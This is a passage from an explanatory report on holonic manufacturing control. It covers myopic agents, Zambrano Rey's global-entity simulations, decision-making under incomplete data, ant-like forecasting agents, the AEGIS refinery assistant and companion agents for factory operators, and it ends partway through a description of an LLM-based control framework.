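The global entity does not need to intervene all the time. In Adam's account, an agent at the bottom can temporarily get a wider view from a supervisor or mediator, or a forecast from an agent with a planning service. Other designs send ant-like software agents ahead through a model of the factory to report expected queues.

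Köhle and colleagues attached the factory state to every message, which gives agents that run on language models much of the data that a socially myopic agent lacks. The state does not include a forecast, so these agents can still be temporally myopic.

Zambrano Rey's own design sets autonomy separately for each of the cell's four control decisions: when to release each product, which machine performs each operation, in what order a machine serves its queue, and which route a shuttle takes. In the fullest version, the global entity decides the release times and chooses the machines. Machines serve their queues first-come, first-served, and shuttles choose their own routes because traffic on the track changes too quickly for central planning.

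This division should also help an operator anticipate what the system will do. If the sequence of machines for each product is fixed, a screen can show it in advance, and only the route remains uncertain. With potential fields alone, both the sequence and the route are uncertain.

### How much the global entity improved the results

An earlier simulation study, *The control of myopic behavior in semi-heterarchical production systems* (Zambrano Rey, Pach and colleagues, 2013), found that a holonic system with mechanisms to control myopia outperformed purely reactive strategies. The study attributed this to a longer planning horizon and a better balance between local and global objectives.

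Zambrano Rey tested the idea in more detail in the thesis, using a simulation of the Valenciennes cell. The orders contained 4 to 28 products, and three or four assembly stations were active. The local agents used either potential fields or the rule of picking the machine that will be free soonest. Zambrano Rey first ran each combination with the local agents alone and then added the global entity.

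The global entity set the release times by simulating the order, measuring how far each product finished from its target time, adjusting the releases and repeating this until the times settled. It chose the machines with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a set of candidate solutions, combines the better ones and discards the worse ones. A simulation of the whole cell then tested the result, including the routes the shuttles would choose for themselves.

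The measure of success was completion-time variance, which describes how widely the finishing times spread around their average. A low variance is useful in just-in-time production, where products should be ready close to the time the customer needs them. When A takes robot 1 in the two-robot example, the products finish at 20 and 40 seconds. The average is 30, and the variance is:

((20 − 30)² + (40 − 30)²) / 2 = 100

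When A takes robot 2, the products finish at 25 and 20 seconds, and the variance is only 6.25. Releasing B 5 seconds late would reduce the variance to 0, but neither product would finish sooner. Completion-time variance therefore measures how close together the products finish, and a slow system can score very well.

The next table gives results for mixed orders with potential fields and three assembly stations. It shows standard deviations instead of variances because variances are in squared seconds, which are hard to picture.

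| Products in the order | Potential fields alone | Global entity sets release times | Global entity also chooses machines | Computing time for the last option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 s | 30 s | 11 s | 25 s |
| 8 | 83 s | 78 s | 36 s | 50 s |
| 16 | 212 s | 206 s | 91 s | 141 s |
| 24 | 287 s | 279 s | 114 s | 375 s |
| 28 | 333 s | 328 s | 162 s | 476 s |

Controlling the release times helps with small orders but makes little difference to large ones, because once the cell is full, products have to queue whatever sequence they enter in. Most of the improvement comes from the choice of machines. A global entity that made both decisions reduced the variance by 72% to 97% across all 20 combinations, which is a 47% to 84% reduction in standard deviation.

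For the smallest order, of four products, adding the fourth assembly station unexpectedly increased the standard deviation from 41 to 70 seconds with potential fields alone. With the global entity making both decisions, it was 11 seconds with or without the fourth station. The local agents used the extra station badly, at least by this measure. For orders of 16 or more, the extra station reduced the spread. Each result for the local agents comes from a single run, so the size of the effect for four products may not be typical.

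These figures probably overstate how much myopia hurts performance, because minimising the variance was an objective of the global entity but not of the local rules. A potential field draws a shuttle to a machine with little work, regardless of whether products finish together. On total production time, potential fields did only 13% worse than the best possible schedule in UPHF's benchmark. That figure is more relevant to a factory that mainly wants high output, while the variance matters more to one that has to ship complete orders at a set time.

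Zambrano Rey also concluded, in a journal article, that the design suits production control because it balances low complexity with the ability to react to disturbances. This is convincing for small orders, but for 28 products the computation took almost eight minutes, a long time to wait after a robot has stopped. Part of the delay came from passing data between two programs, and a current computer would be faster. The shuttles could also follow potential fields until the new plan was ready.

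### Disturbances and trials on the real cell

To test how the system responds to a disturbance, Zambrano Rey simulated an assembly station that unexpectedly needed maintenance for between 100 and 700 seconds. In one version, the global entity controlled both release times and machine choices, and calculated a new solution when the station stopped and again when it returned. In the other, the global entity controlled only release times, and the shuttles chose machines using potential fields. The score measured how far from their due date the products finished.

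With 4 products, leaving the choice of machines to the shuttles made the score 20% worse. With 8 or 16 products the difference was 5%, and with 24 or 28 it was only 1%. The cell was full and one station short, so the global entity had few alternatives. The potential fields did almost as well with much less computation.

The global entity could therefore hand the choice of machines back to the shuttles when the cell is saturated. Zambrano Rey suggests this kind of switching but did not test it. Switching would save computing time when a quick response matters most. However, the decision-maker would change in the middle of a disturbance, when the operator is already busy, so the screen would have to make the change obvious.

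Zambrano Rey then ran four trials on the real cell, using orders of 4 and 8 products. In two of them, an assembly station was out of service for 40 or 60 seconds. The global entity controlled release times and machines in all four, so there was no trial of the local agents alone for comparison. The trials show that the system works on real equipment and give the accuracy of its forecasts, but they do not measure the improvement over local control.

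Without the outage, the products missed their due date by more than the simulation had predicted, and the score was 9% worse for 4 products and 13% worse for 8. With the outage, it was 17% and 20% worse than the latest prediction. The simulation used fixed transport times and left out small delays, such as the time track gates take to turn. During the outage, only one station could mount axes, and shuttles crowded around it.

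The forecasts also changed a lot during the trials. For the order of 8 products with an outage, the global entity first predicted a deviation score of 73. The forecast rose to 188 when the station stopped and fell to 135 when it returned. The actual score was 161. An operator who had promised a delivery time based on the first forecast would have been badly wrong.

All four final results were worse than the latest forecast. A plant could correct for this by adding a margin based on its own records, but four trials are too few to say how large the margin should be. Until there are more trials, showing the operator a range and the time of the last update would be safer than showing a single figure.

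## Deciding with incomplete data in ill-structured situations

When a machine stops in the middle of a shift, the operator has to decide whether to wait for it or send its work elsewhere. This decision is ill-structured because the operator usually does not know how long the repair will take or which routes the agents will choose in the meantime. Experienced people often make such decisions quickly and well, but the habits they rely on can also mislead them. The control system can supply some of the missing data.

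### Well-structured and ill-structured problems

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, called a problem well structured to the extent that it meets six conditions:

- There is a definite test for any proposed solution.
- The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state in between.
- The solver can represent every move from one state to another.
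- Any knowledge the solver may acquire about the problem also fits into the representation.
- If the solution involves acting on the world, the representation predicts the effects with complete accuracy.
- All of this takes a practicable amount of computation and search.

An ill-structured problem is any problem that isn't well structured, which includes most problems. Simon argued that even chess is well structured only over a single move, because over a whole game the opponent's replies keep changing the problem. Problems mostly become well structured when someone prepares them for a solver. For example, a scheduling problem is well structured for a program because an engineer has decided which machines, operations and times to include. When a conveyor jams, the most important fact may be one the engineer left out.

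Simon also divided a decision into four phases: intelligence, design, choice and review (Pomerol and Adam, 2008, *Understanding the Legacy of Herbert Simon to Decision Support Systems*). Derigent and colleagues extend his ideas into a longer sequence for holons. The two lists correspond roughly as follows.

| Simon's phase | Activities of a holon | When a drilling machine stops |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Monitoring, triggering | Notice the growing queue and judge that it needs a response |
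| Design | Designing possible decisions | Think of waiting or using another machine |
| Choice | Evaluating in advance, deciding | Estimate the delay under each option and pick one |
| (none) | Applying the decision | Redirect the parts |
| Review | Evaluating afterwards | Compare the actual delay with the estimate |

Optimisation software is best at choosing between options once somebody has listed them and their costs. In an ill-structured situation, much of the difficulty comes earlier, in working out what has happened and what anyone could do about it.

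### Missing data when every sensor works

A sensor measures what is happening in one place now, but a decision about a stopped machine also depends on what happens elsewhere and later. Monostori, Valckenaers and colleagues (2015), in *Cooperative Control in Production and Logistics*, note that the basic PROSA architecture provides no information about facts remote in space or time. The operator therefore lacks this information, as do the myopic agents.

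Some of the missing data exist elsewhere in the system, such as the length of the queue at a machine on the far side of the factory. Other data do not exist yet. No sensor can measure which station a shuttle will choose at its next junction, or how long a repair will take when the technician has not yet opened the cover. Companies may also withhold data. Van Brussel and Valckenaers describe a network of heat-treatment factories that share work without disclosing sensitive information to one another.

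Better instruments help only when the data already exist and someone is willing to share them. Otherwise, the operator needs either a forecast or a way to decide without one.

### The decision ladder

In the 1970s Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at the Risø laboratory in Denmark, developed the decision ladder, a map of the steps an operator may take between an alarm and a response. The operator climbs one side to analyse the situation and comes down the other to plan what to do.

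In the reactor example, scale is slowly blocking the cooling valve. On the way up, the operator notices something unusual, collects readings and identifies the state of the plant (a restricted valve). At the top, the operator predicts the consequences and weighs them against goals such as finishing the batch and keeping the reactor safe. On the way down, the operator chooses a target state, defines the task (moving the flow to a standby valve), plans the sequence of actions and carries it out.

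Experienced operators rarely take every step, so the ladder has shortcuts. An operator who has seen the pattern before may go directly from the readings to the task, and one who hears a familiar alarm may go straight to the procedure for it. Newcomers have to take every step, as do experts facing an unfamiliar fault.

Knowing what each shortcut leaves out helps a designer decide what the display should show. An operator who jumps from the alarm to the procedure never identifies the state of the plant. Skipping that step is safe only if the alarm has one likely cause. If high temperature can mean either a blocked valve or a reaction that has begun to heat itself, the display should show which is happening before offering a procedure.

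### Recognition-primed decisions

The psychologist Gary Klein found a similar pattern when his team asked commanders in city fire departments about emergencies they had recently handled. The commanders rarely compared even two options, and insisted that they had not been "making choices" at all. *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) presents this finding alongside other research on how experienced people decide outside the laboratory.

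Klein's explanation is the recognition-primed decision model. The commander recognises what type of fire it is, and this brings to mind plausible goals, the cues to watch, what should happen next and the typical response. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out the response to see whether anything would go wrong. If the commander finds a flaw, they modify the response, or reject it and consider the next most typical one. They choose the first option that seems workable, which may not be the best.

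In one case, a commander saw a fire in the laundry chute of a four-storey apartment building. There was no smoke outside, so he judged that the fire had just started and sent crews to the first and second floors to put it out from above. They reported that it had already spread past them. He went back to the front of the building, saw smoke coming from under the roof, and realised that the fire had reached the fourth floor. He called for a second unit and switched his crews to search and rescue. They got everyone out, but the building was gutted.

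The commander's first assessment was wrong, but he recovered because it included the expectation that his crews could get above the fire. When they couldn't, he had a reason to reconsider. An operator can do the same by noting, for example, that the queue at station 2 should be down to three parts by 10:15. If it isn't, the operator has probably misunderstood the problem.

Klein's model is based largely on people's later accounts of their own thinking. He concedes that the commanders may have compared options unconsciously or reported unreliably, but puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that they did, which does not settle the matter. His better argument is that many of these decisions had to be made in less than a minute, and people are unlikely to complete a systematic comparison in that time.

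### Where recognition succeeds and misleads

Recognition works best for experts who interpret cues in a field where they know the underlying causes. Klein and colleagues cite a study of experienced neonatal intensive care nurses who could recognise the onset of life-threatening infection 24 to 48 hours before laboratory tests could confirm it. Experts have much less advantage when they must combine large amounts of data to judge probabilities, especially if they never learn how their judgements turned out. Studies of clinical psychologists, college admissions officers and economic forecasters found that expertise helped little. Simple mathematical formulas typically do better than experts at such tasks.

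This suggests a way to divide work in control rooms. Software can combine the travel times and queues of thirty shuttles, and the operator can judge whether an odd noise from a gearbox makes the result irrelevant.

Recognition can also be quick, confident and wrong. *Decision Making in Action* describes a banker who had attacks of severe pain on the left side of his face. An emergency physician suspected stress at work. A dentist replaced two worn fillings, even though they were on the right side, and another specialist performed a root canal. None of this helped. A neurologist then took less than five minutes to recognise trigeminal neuralgia, a nerve disorder that a drug could control. Each of the others had found a kind of problem they already knew.

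Reliable patterns are hard to learn in factories run by cooperating agents. A full queue may clear by itself or block the track, depending on where the shuttles are. An intervention's effect may appear minutes later at a different station, which makes it hard to connect with its cause. Operators who have spent years in such a factory can therefore be more confident than their skill justifies.

### Ant-like agents and short-term forecasts

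Paul Valckenaers, Hendrik Van Brussel and their colleagues designed a way to supply the missing view without a central planner. In their delegate multi-agent system, a holon hands part of its job to a swarm of small, short-lived software agents with little memory. They modeled the system on an ant colony, where ants mark the way to food with a scent that evaporates unless other ants renew it. An ant can therefore find distant food by following a trail that it senses locally.

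Van Brussel and Valckenaers describe three kinds of agent. Feasibility agents leave information along the possible routes about what each machine can do. Exploring agents try out routes for an order in a software model of the factory. Intention agents notify the machines of the order's chosen route.

One of their case studies was a plant that heat-treats metal parts, some of which must not wait long between processes. Suppose a basket of gears arrives at such a plant at 10:00. It needs an hour of hardening and half an hour of tempering, with no more than 20 minutes between them. Its journey, with invented times, could go like this:

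1. The signposts tell the order holon that it can use either of two hardening furnaces, and that both lead on to the tempering furnace.
2. One exploring agent tries furnace 1, which is free from 10:10 to 11:10. The tempering furnace is busy until 11:40, so the gears would wait 30 minutes. The product holon, which holds the recipe, rules this out.
3. Another exploring agent tries furnace 2, which is free from 10:30. Hardening would end at 11:30, tempering would start at 11:40, and the gears would be ready at 12:10.
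4. The order holon keeps a varied set of candidate routes and discards old ones. Shortly before processing is due to start, it selects the route through furnace 2, and intention agents book both furnaces.
5. The order holon keeps sending out both exploring and intention agents. They look for better routes and renew the bookings, which otherwise expire.

A myopic agent would have chosen furnace 1 because it was free sooner, and the gears would have waited too long. Some exploring agents look for promising routes, while others avoid the busiest machines. If an order has a fixed delivery time, the agents can work backwards from delivery.

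Together, the bookings forecast each machine's workload and each order's route and completion time over the short term. If furnace 2 breaks down at 10:20 and the repair takes 30 minutes, exploring agents will find that hardening now ends at 11:50 and the gears are ready at 12:20. The order loses only 10 minutes, because the gears would have spent part of the repair time waiting anyway. An operator who sees only the stopped furnace could not easily work this out.

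The researchers also tried the method on two autonomous wheelchairs that had to pass through a narrow corridor in opposite directions. In a failed run without coordination, both entered at almost the same time and got stuck. When each had to reserve the corridor first, one waited outside until the other had passed. Such forecasts also let a robot compare the wait with the time a longer route would take.

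### Changing intentions and inaccurate models

A forecast based on orders' intentions is accurate only if the orders stick to them. If one order switches furnaces to save a minute, every forecast that relied on its old booking is wrong, and other orders may switch in response. Valckenaers and Van Brussel (2005) therefore included a social control mechanism that holds orders sufficiently to their declared intentions. Its strictness is a compromise, because orders must still be able to switch when a machine breaks down.

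Even a stable order can lose its place. Monostori and colleagues point out that a higher-priority order may take a slot after an exploring agent has reported the slot as free. Bookings that expire unless renewed remove outdated information, but with a delay. If a booking lasts 90 seconds, a furnace can look busy for up to 90 seconds after its order is cancelled.

The other source of error is the software model of the factory. Monostori and colleagues describe a forecasting prototype for a company that builds products layer by layer with a laser. The machine makes several products at once, and fitting them into its workspace requires long computations and often human help. Forecasting agents cannot repeat this work at every refresh, so the developers gave them an approximation. When the approximation is inaccurate, the system treats the error as a disturbance and plans again.

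That approach keeps production going, but it corrects the forecast only after the difference has appeared. The operator gets no warning that a particular forecast is likely to be poor. Monostori and colleagues report that the prototype generated forecasts together with the company's own software, but give no accuracy figures.

### What a two-minute check is worth

Sometimes the operator can get missing data, but it takes time. Suppose a machine has stopped and the repair will take either 5 or 30 minutes, with equal odds. Rerouting the parts is equivalent to losing 12 minutes. The operator can also spend 2 minutes asking the technician, who can tell how long the repair will take.

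| Option | Cost if the repair takes 5 minutes | Cost if it takes 30 minutes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 5 | 30 | 17.5 |
| Reroute at once | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Check, then choose the cheaper option | 2 + 5 = 7 | 2 + 12 = 14 | 10.5 |

Without the check, the operator should reroute. The check lets the operator wait if the repair is short and reroute if it is long, which lowers the average delay to 10.5 minutes. The information saves 3.5 minutes, so a check is worth making if it takes less time than that.

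If the technician's estimate is right only 80% of the time, the average cost of checking rises to 13, and the operator would do better to reroute immediately. The estimate has to be right more than 88% of the time to justify the 2 minutes spent checking. Even with a reliable technician, checking is worthwhile only if the chance of a short repair is between about 29% and 89%, because outside that range the operator is already sure enough to act.

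A forecast from the agents can change the delays in the table. If the parts had as much slack as the basket of gears, a 30-minute repair would delay them by only 10 minutes. Waiting would then cause less delay than rerouting in either case, so there would be no reason to check.

### An option that no model listed

Now suppose the operator realises that a colleague could do the stopped machine's work by hand at a repair bench, losing only 6 minutes. This is better than the 10.5 minutes in the table. It also makes the check pointless, because checking and then choosing between the bench and a short wait would lose 7.5 minutes on average. The information seemed to be worth 3.5 minutes only because the bench was missing from the list of options.

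More precise odds would not have revealed the bench, because the calculation picks the lowest-cost option in the table and the bench was not in it. A designer could add a row called "something else", but could not fill in its costs until someone had identified the option. Simon similarly argued that an architect designing a house can never list enough structures and materials to rule out a new alternative.

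The plant can estimate whether looking for a new option is worthwhile. If a minute's thought sometimes produces a workaround as good as the bench, and the operator otherwise makes the check, the minute is worth spending when it succeeds more than about 22% of the time. The plant could get a rough success rate from its records of past breakdowns, but somebody would still have to come up with the workaround.

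### Whether open systems make room for human solutions

Derigent and colleagues claim that holonic systems leave room for such solutions because holons are autonomous and the systems are open, meaning that holons can join, leave or change their relationships with little outside intervention. Someone would add the repair bench by creating a resource holon for it and adding the manual operation to the recipe in the product holon. Feasibility agents would then spread the information, and orders could find the bench without anyone rewriting their routes.

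This is an advantage over a central schedule that somebody has to recompute. But a person still has to enter the operation, its duration and its quality requirements while the machine is down, and every minute this takes reduces the benefit. Some workarounds, such as asking a customer to accept half the delivery today, also fit poorly into a system of machines and orders.

Autonomy can even work against the operator. In PROSA, a person's schedule is only advice, so an order holon that relies on an optimistic repair time may leave the bench and return to the queue for the broken machine. The operator needs a way to make an instruction binding, at least for a limited time.

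The evidence covers parts of the claim. The heat-treatment case study included a design that let new companies and equipment join the network as needed. Derigent and colleagues also mention a study of a tyre factory in which holonic control raised productivity by 4% over classical control in two scenarios with machine breakdowns. Neither study tested whether the system helped a person put an unexpected idea into practice. *Human-Machine Cooperation in Self-organized Production Systems* proposes designing for such cooperation with cognitive work analysis, which uses Rasmussen's ladder. It describes applications to a collaborative robot, a swarm of autonomous vehicles and a set of intelligent products as future work.

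Klein's research shows experienced people handling emergencies well, but it does not fill the gap. His commanders mostly retrieved a typical response. Inventing a new one requires the long climb up the ladder, which takes time and a good understanding of the process. Programs may also be able to invent responses. Simon saw "nothing magical here in the problem solver being human", and argued that programs could also draw on knowledge from outside the original statement of a problem. Leaving room for unlisted options could therefore benefit software agents as well as operators.

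To test this directly, researchers could stop a machine in a simulated factory where a good workaround exists but is missing from the model. Some operators would have a holonic controller and others a central one. The researchers could measure how many operators found the workaround, how long they took to get the system to use it, and how often the agents later undid it. An open architecture should help operators put a workaround into use faster, but there is no obvious reason it would help them think of one.

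## Companion agents: how an assistant is paired with an operator

An operator who has thought of a good workaround still has to figure out its side effects and get dozens of agents to follow it, often with alarms sounding. A companion agent, called a companion holon in holonic research, could help with both. The idea is older than that research. The US military wanted such software for pilots in the 1980s, and a consortium led by the automation company Honeywell adapted the idea for refineries in the 1990s.

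### From the cockpit to the refinery

The Pilot's Associate was a joint programme of the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It was meant to help aircraft commanders with all decisions in the cockpit, according to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*. *The Pilot's Associate* (Rouse and Hummel, 1987) presented it as a way to improve situation awareness. *Pilot's Associate* (Banks and Lizza, 1991) describes five cooperating subsystems. Two assessed the situation and the status of the aircraft's systems, two made plans, and one was the interface to the pilot.

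Honeywell, which was also working on an associate for army helicopters, wanted to reuse this research in petrochemical plants. Its refinery system was called the Abnormal Event Guidance and Information System (AEGIS). Cochran, Miller and Bullemer compared the two settings in *Abnormal Situation Management in Petrochemical Plants*.

| | Aircraft associates | AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Main users | 1 or 2 | 5 to 15 |
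| Variables to monitor | Hundreds | Thousands, up to 10,000 |
| Time for a critical decision | Seconds to minutes | Seconds to hours |
| How often it intervenes | Continuously during a mission | Perhaps four times a week |
| Who has authority | The pilot | Depends on the situation, company policy and the operator's preference |

Petrochemical plants also differ from one another far more than aircraft do, so each site needs its own version of the assistant. Honeywell could most directly reuse the method of choosing what to show. Cochran and colleagues list four inputs the software needs: what the operators are doing, what information each task requires, which displays and sound channels are available, and which information matters most when there is too much for the person or the screen. For instance, a spoken warning should not interrupt a radio call, and a colour-coded one is useless on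 a monochrome display.

### The six roles of AEGIS

Bullemer, Cochran and colleagues (1997), in *Managing Abnormal Situations II*, divide the work of AEGIS into six roles:

- The State Estimator condenses sensor data into a few statements, such as that a particular valve is stuck 24% open, and attaches a certainty to each.
- The Goal Setter ranks what to achieve. Stopping a runaway reaction comes before raising output.
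- The Planner assembles a sequence of actions, mostly from a library of plant procedures.
- The Executor carries out the steps or assigns them to people, then checks the results.
- The Communicator chooses who gets each message and on which device.
- The Monitor looks for weaknesses in AEGIS itself. If the Planner assumes that a boiler loses pressure at 50 psi a minute and the last three attempts achieved only 30, the Monitor can report the discrepancy to the engineers.

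The programs behind these roles post their results in a shared memory area called a blackboard, using a common vocabulary of situations, goals, plans and actions. Engineers can therefore replace one diagnostic program without rewriting everything that depends on it.

Bullemer and colleagues use a runaway reaction to show how uncertainty complicates the Goal Setter's task. Quenching the reaction would take the process off line for two to four hours, while failing to quench it within 15 minutes could ruin a $100,000 reactor. They ask what the Goal Setter should do if the State Estimator puts the likelihood of a runaway at only 0.125, and leave the question open. If the reactor would certainly be lost without quenching and certainly be saved with it, the expected loss from waiting is:

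0.125 × $100,000 = $12,500

Quenching is financially worthwhile if a three-hour stop would lose less than about $4,200 of production an hour. Any danger to people would justify accepting a larger loss. An operator can make this comparison only if the screen shows the likelihood, because the instruction "quench the reaction" would look the same at 0.125 as at 0.95.

The developers tested the first AEGIS prototype on a simulated refinery unit in 22 scenarios, and it consistently identified the problems. In the slow scenarios, a reading drifted by up to 15% of its range over an hour, and AEGIS identified the problem, on average, before the drift reached 5%. At a steady rate, a 15% drift would reach 5% after 20 minutes, leaving the operator another 40 minutes before the full deviation.

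This was a test of diagnosis, and a good diagnosis helps only if the operator uses it. In 1997, operators from the member companies were testing whether they handled upsets better with a second prototype than with existing control systems. *Projection and Reaction for Decision Support in Refineries* (Krebsbach and Musliner, 2005) reviews the project in detail but gives no figures from such a comparison.

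The consortium thought the research was worth continuing. The first phase cost $16.6 million, of which the US government paid 49%, and the members paid for all of the next three years, according to Process Engineering's *Extension for abnormality research*. Honeywell claimed that some of the techniques showed promise for detecting faults hours or even days before ordinary alarms. Neither the funding nor the claim measures how well operators performed.

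### What went wrong in practice

Krebsbach and Musliner report that operators had to check off each completed task to keep the software synchronized with the team. Operators strongly resisted this extra work, and the developers could not rely on them to do it. Sensors could not always replace the check-offs. If someone closed a valve by hand, the temperature might take 20 minutes to change noticeably, which was too long to delay the next step.

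Operators also had little idea of what AEGIS was going to do next. Its planning software chose a procedure for each goal only when it reached that goal, because the best choice depended on conditions at the time. Krebsbach and Musliner still consider this correct engineering, but it hid the overall plan from the people supervising it. They added notes to the stored procedures, and the software used these notes to produce an outline on the screen. An operator could then see the steps ahead, take one over, and report whether it had succeeded. The notes made the procedures harder to write, and plant staff were already worried about maintaining the procedures.

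Refineries also had to submit written procedures to the US workplace safety regulator. Nobody could approve a plan in advance, or print it for training, if the software assembled it during an emergency. Krebsbach and Musliner proposed working out the most likely course of the whole plan in advance and recording the assumptions behind each step. If an assumption failed, the software would revise only the steps that depended on it.

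An assistant could improve on a written procedure. When a refinery's cracking unit loses combustion air, the beginner's procedure stops two of the feeds, cuts the main feed to a fixed 20,000 barrels a day and adds pure oxygen. An experienced operator keeps more of the unit running by calculating how much oxygen is missing, replacing as much as the safety limit allows, and cutting each feed according to how much carbon the unit can no longer burn because of the remaining shortage. Software can do this arithmetic during an upset, and an operator can compare the answer with the fixed procedure.

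### What supports the companion holon

Derigent and colleagues claim that a companion holon is easy to add and makes the operator more aware, citing *Predicting the unexpected*, a 2011 paper by Paul Valckenaers, Hendrik Van Brussel and others. They report no companion design or experimental result from that paper. Its title recalls the same researchers' work on short-term forecasts. A companion could use such forecasts, but they would make the operator more aware only if the operator saw and understood them.

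Other research on holonic systems describes user assistance as a feature still to be built. *Cooperation between a Holonic Schedule Execution System and the i2 Factory Planner* tested a holonic system that used a commercial program's schedule as a guideline. Performance improved, but the experiments showed that the system needed to interpret the schedule more intelligently and help its user with analysis.

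There have also been few factories in which to test companion holons. Valette (2022), in *Toward an anthropocentric approach for intelligent manufacturing systems' control architectures*, finds that architectures combining central and local control are "hardly present in the industrial landscape" after 20 years of research, and suggests that poor acceptance by people may be one reason.

An open architecture probably makes a companion easier to connect, but the experience with AEGIS suggests that most of the work is encoding the plant's procedures, keeping them up to date, and finding a way for the software to follow what people are doing.

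### One breakdown from alarm to action

A companion needs data on the process, the other agents' planned actions, and the operator's goals and actions. It can use this data for five functions.

| Function | Main inputs | What the operator gets |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Alarms and the operator's current task | One message for a group of related alarms |
| Explain | Sensor history and maintenance records | Likely causes, with the readings behind them |
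| Forecast | Other agents' routes and bookings | Expected queues and delays |
| Propose | The operator's goals and the forecast | Options, or a question about a missing fact |
| Check | The operator's command and a simulation | Confirmation, or a question before anything moves |

Suppose a factory has two drilling machines and a bench where someone can drill by hand. Drill 1 stops at 10:00 with six parts on their way to it. With invented figures, the companion could handle the breakdown like this:

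1. Within a minute, the drill's fault alarm, a full-queue alarm and three late-order warnings have sounded. The companion groups all five under the stopped drill.
2. The motor's current had been rising for 20 minutes. The companion displays this trend and two possible causes: a worn drill bit, which takes 10 minutes to change, or a faulty motor, which takes over an hour.
3. All six parts are now heading for drill 2, whose queue has room for two. The companion forecasts that the other four will block the track at about 10:06.
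4. It offers two options. The operator can hold four parts upstream, or send the two parts of urgent order 17 to the bench and hold only two. No sensor shows whether anyone is free to use the bench, so the companion puts that question on the screen.
5. The operator knows that a colleague is free and chooses the bench, but types order 71. The companion tries the command in a digital twin, a running software copy of the factory. Order 71 needs no drilling, so the companion displays both order numbers and waits.
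6. The operator corrects the number. The companion instructs order 17's agent to use the bench and makes the instruction binding for 30 minutes.
7. A scanner at the bench registers both parts at 10:05, so the operator does not have to check anything off. If the parts had failed to arrive by 10:08, the companion would have sent an alert.

The check in step 5 catches a typing error because the mistaken command makes no sense in the simulation, but it would not catch a bad judgement. For example, if another customer needed its parts more urgently and nobody had entered that in the system, the digital twin would still accept order 17.

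### Know-how-to-cooperate and the common work space

Marie-Pierre Pacaux-Lemoine and Patrick Millot, who study human-machine cooperation, distinguish two kinds of ability that a person or machine needs when sharing a task. Know-how is the ability to do the task itself by gathering information, diagnosing, deciding and acting. Know-how-to-cooperate is the ability to do it with a partner. This includes tracking what the partner is doing and intends to do, detecting conflicts with them, and making one's own intentions clear.

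A companion agent that diagnoses a worn drill bit has know-how, but it lacks know-how-to-cooperate if it keeps recommending a call to the technician after the operator has already called. The operator needs both abilities too. For example, the operator has to learn that the companion has no data on who is free to work at the bench.

The common work space, usually a shared display, is where the operator and the machine each enter their information, diagnosis, intended decision or action so that the entries can be compared. Suppose the companion's diagnosis is a worn bit, but the operator has heard grinding from the motor and enters a motor fault. The disagreement is visible at 10:02. Without the common work space, it might become apparent only after the technician had changed the bit and the drill had stopped again.

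The operator and the assistant can settle a disagreement by presenting their evidence and negotiating, or one can accept the other's view or impose its own. Negotiation makes the best use of what both know but takes the longest, so designers have to decide in advance who may impose a decision when time runs out.

*Human-machine cooperation to design Intelligent Manufacturing Systems* applies the two kinds of ability to an operator working with a self-organising production system, and reports better overall performance and acceptability in first results with an assistance system. UPHF has also set out to evaluate a common work space and a "safety filter" for managing incidents.

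A common work space depends on operators entering their views, which is the kind of extra work refinery operators refused to do for AEGIS. The companion should therefore infer what it can from the operator's commands and ask only when the answer would change what happens next. For example, it should ask why the drill failed, because the cause determines whether the parts should wait 10 minutes or go elsewhere.

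### Advising, acting and steering the other agents

A companion can leave the decision to the operator or act on its own. Cochran and colleagues expected this to vary between plants, but it can also vary between actions, depending on how much harm a mistake would do. Holding two parts upstream for two minutes does almost no harm, so the companion could do it immediately and tell the operator afterwards. Quenching a reactor stops production for hours, so the operator should decide as long as there is time.

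In a factory with autonomous agents, designers must also choose how the companion should carry out a decision. It can influence the local agents by changing the information they use, or bypass them with a direct command.

Potential fields show the difference. Suppose stations A and B are equally far away and attract shuttles with strengths of 180 and 150. The operator wants to relieve A. If the companion lowers A's field by 40, to 140, the next shuttle goes to B. That shuttle brings 20 seconds of work, which reduces B's field to 130, so the following shuttle goes to A. The agents spread the load by themselves, and if B breaks down they will all return to A. However, the operator cannot be sure where any particular shuttle will go.

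With a direct command, every shuttle goes to B. The outcome is easier to predict until B's queue fills up or B breaks down. The shuttles may then keep following an order that no longer makes sense, so a direct command needs an expiry time. Other agents may also have planned around A, so the companion has to inform the agents that the command affects. A direct command suits a single urgent order, as in the drilling example, or a machine that must stop. Influence is better for shifting the general flow of work.

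### What the companion should reveal

To judge an agent's proposal, an operator needs to know something about what it is based on. Jessie Chen and Michael Barnes's 2014 model of agent transparency, which builds on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, sets out what an agent should make clear. In *Shared Mental Models as a Way of Managing Transparency*, Scali and Macredie summarise this as the agent's goals, actions, reasoning and expectations of future states.

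| What to reveal | In the drilling example |
|---|---|
| Goals and actions | Keep the track clear by holding two parts upstream |
| Reasoning | Six parts need drilling, drill 2 has room for two, and the bench can take two |
| Expected outcome | The held parts can use drill 1 from about 10:15 if the bit is worn, but a motor fault would add at least 50 minutes |

The last row gives both possible outcomes because the diagnosis is uncertain. If the companion showed only "10:15", an operator who suspected a motor fault would not realise that the estimate depended on the bit.

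Scali and Macredie argue that this kind of openness breaks down as a situation becomes more complex. The operator has more information to take in and less time to do it, and the software may be using calculations that nobody can explain quickly. In their example, a driver's software navigator can show the exact position of each stop if there are only a few. When new stops keep arriving, it could show the next one precisely and the rest only as areas of high or low density.

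Scali and Macredie propose switching to a more abstract picture when the detailed one becomes unmanageable. The mass balance that would have exposed the fault at Milford Haven is one such picture, since "more is flowing in than out" is easier to grasp than dozens of separate readings. But abstraction always removes some detail, and a display that changes form during an emergency could confuse the operator further. They recommend practising with both pictures beforehand and marking the switch clearly. They present all this as a hypothesis to test experimentally.

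### Assistants built on language models

Large language models allow an operator to question a companion in ordinary language, and allow the companion to read shift logs and manuals that older software could not interpret. They also generate plausible errors, so developers surround them with checks. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, published one such framework in July 2025. It has five components:

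1. A monitoring agent compares measurements with their permitted limits and starts the process when something deviates.
2. An action agent proposes a response.
3. A simulation, ideally a digital twin, tries the response out.
4. A validation agent checks the result against the rules. If it finds a violation, it reports which limit the response would break.
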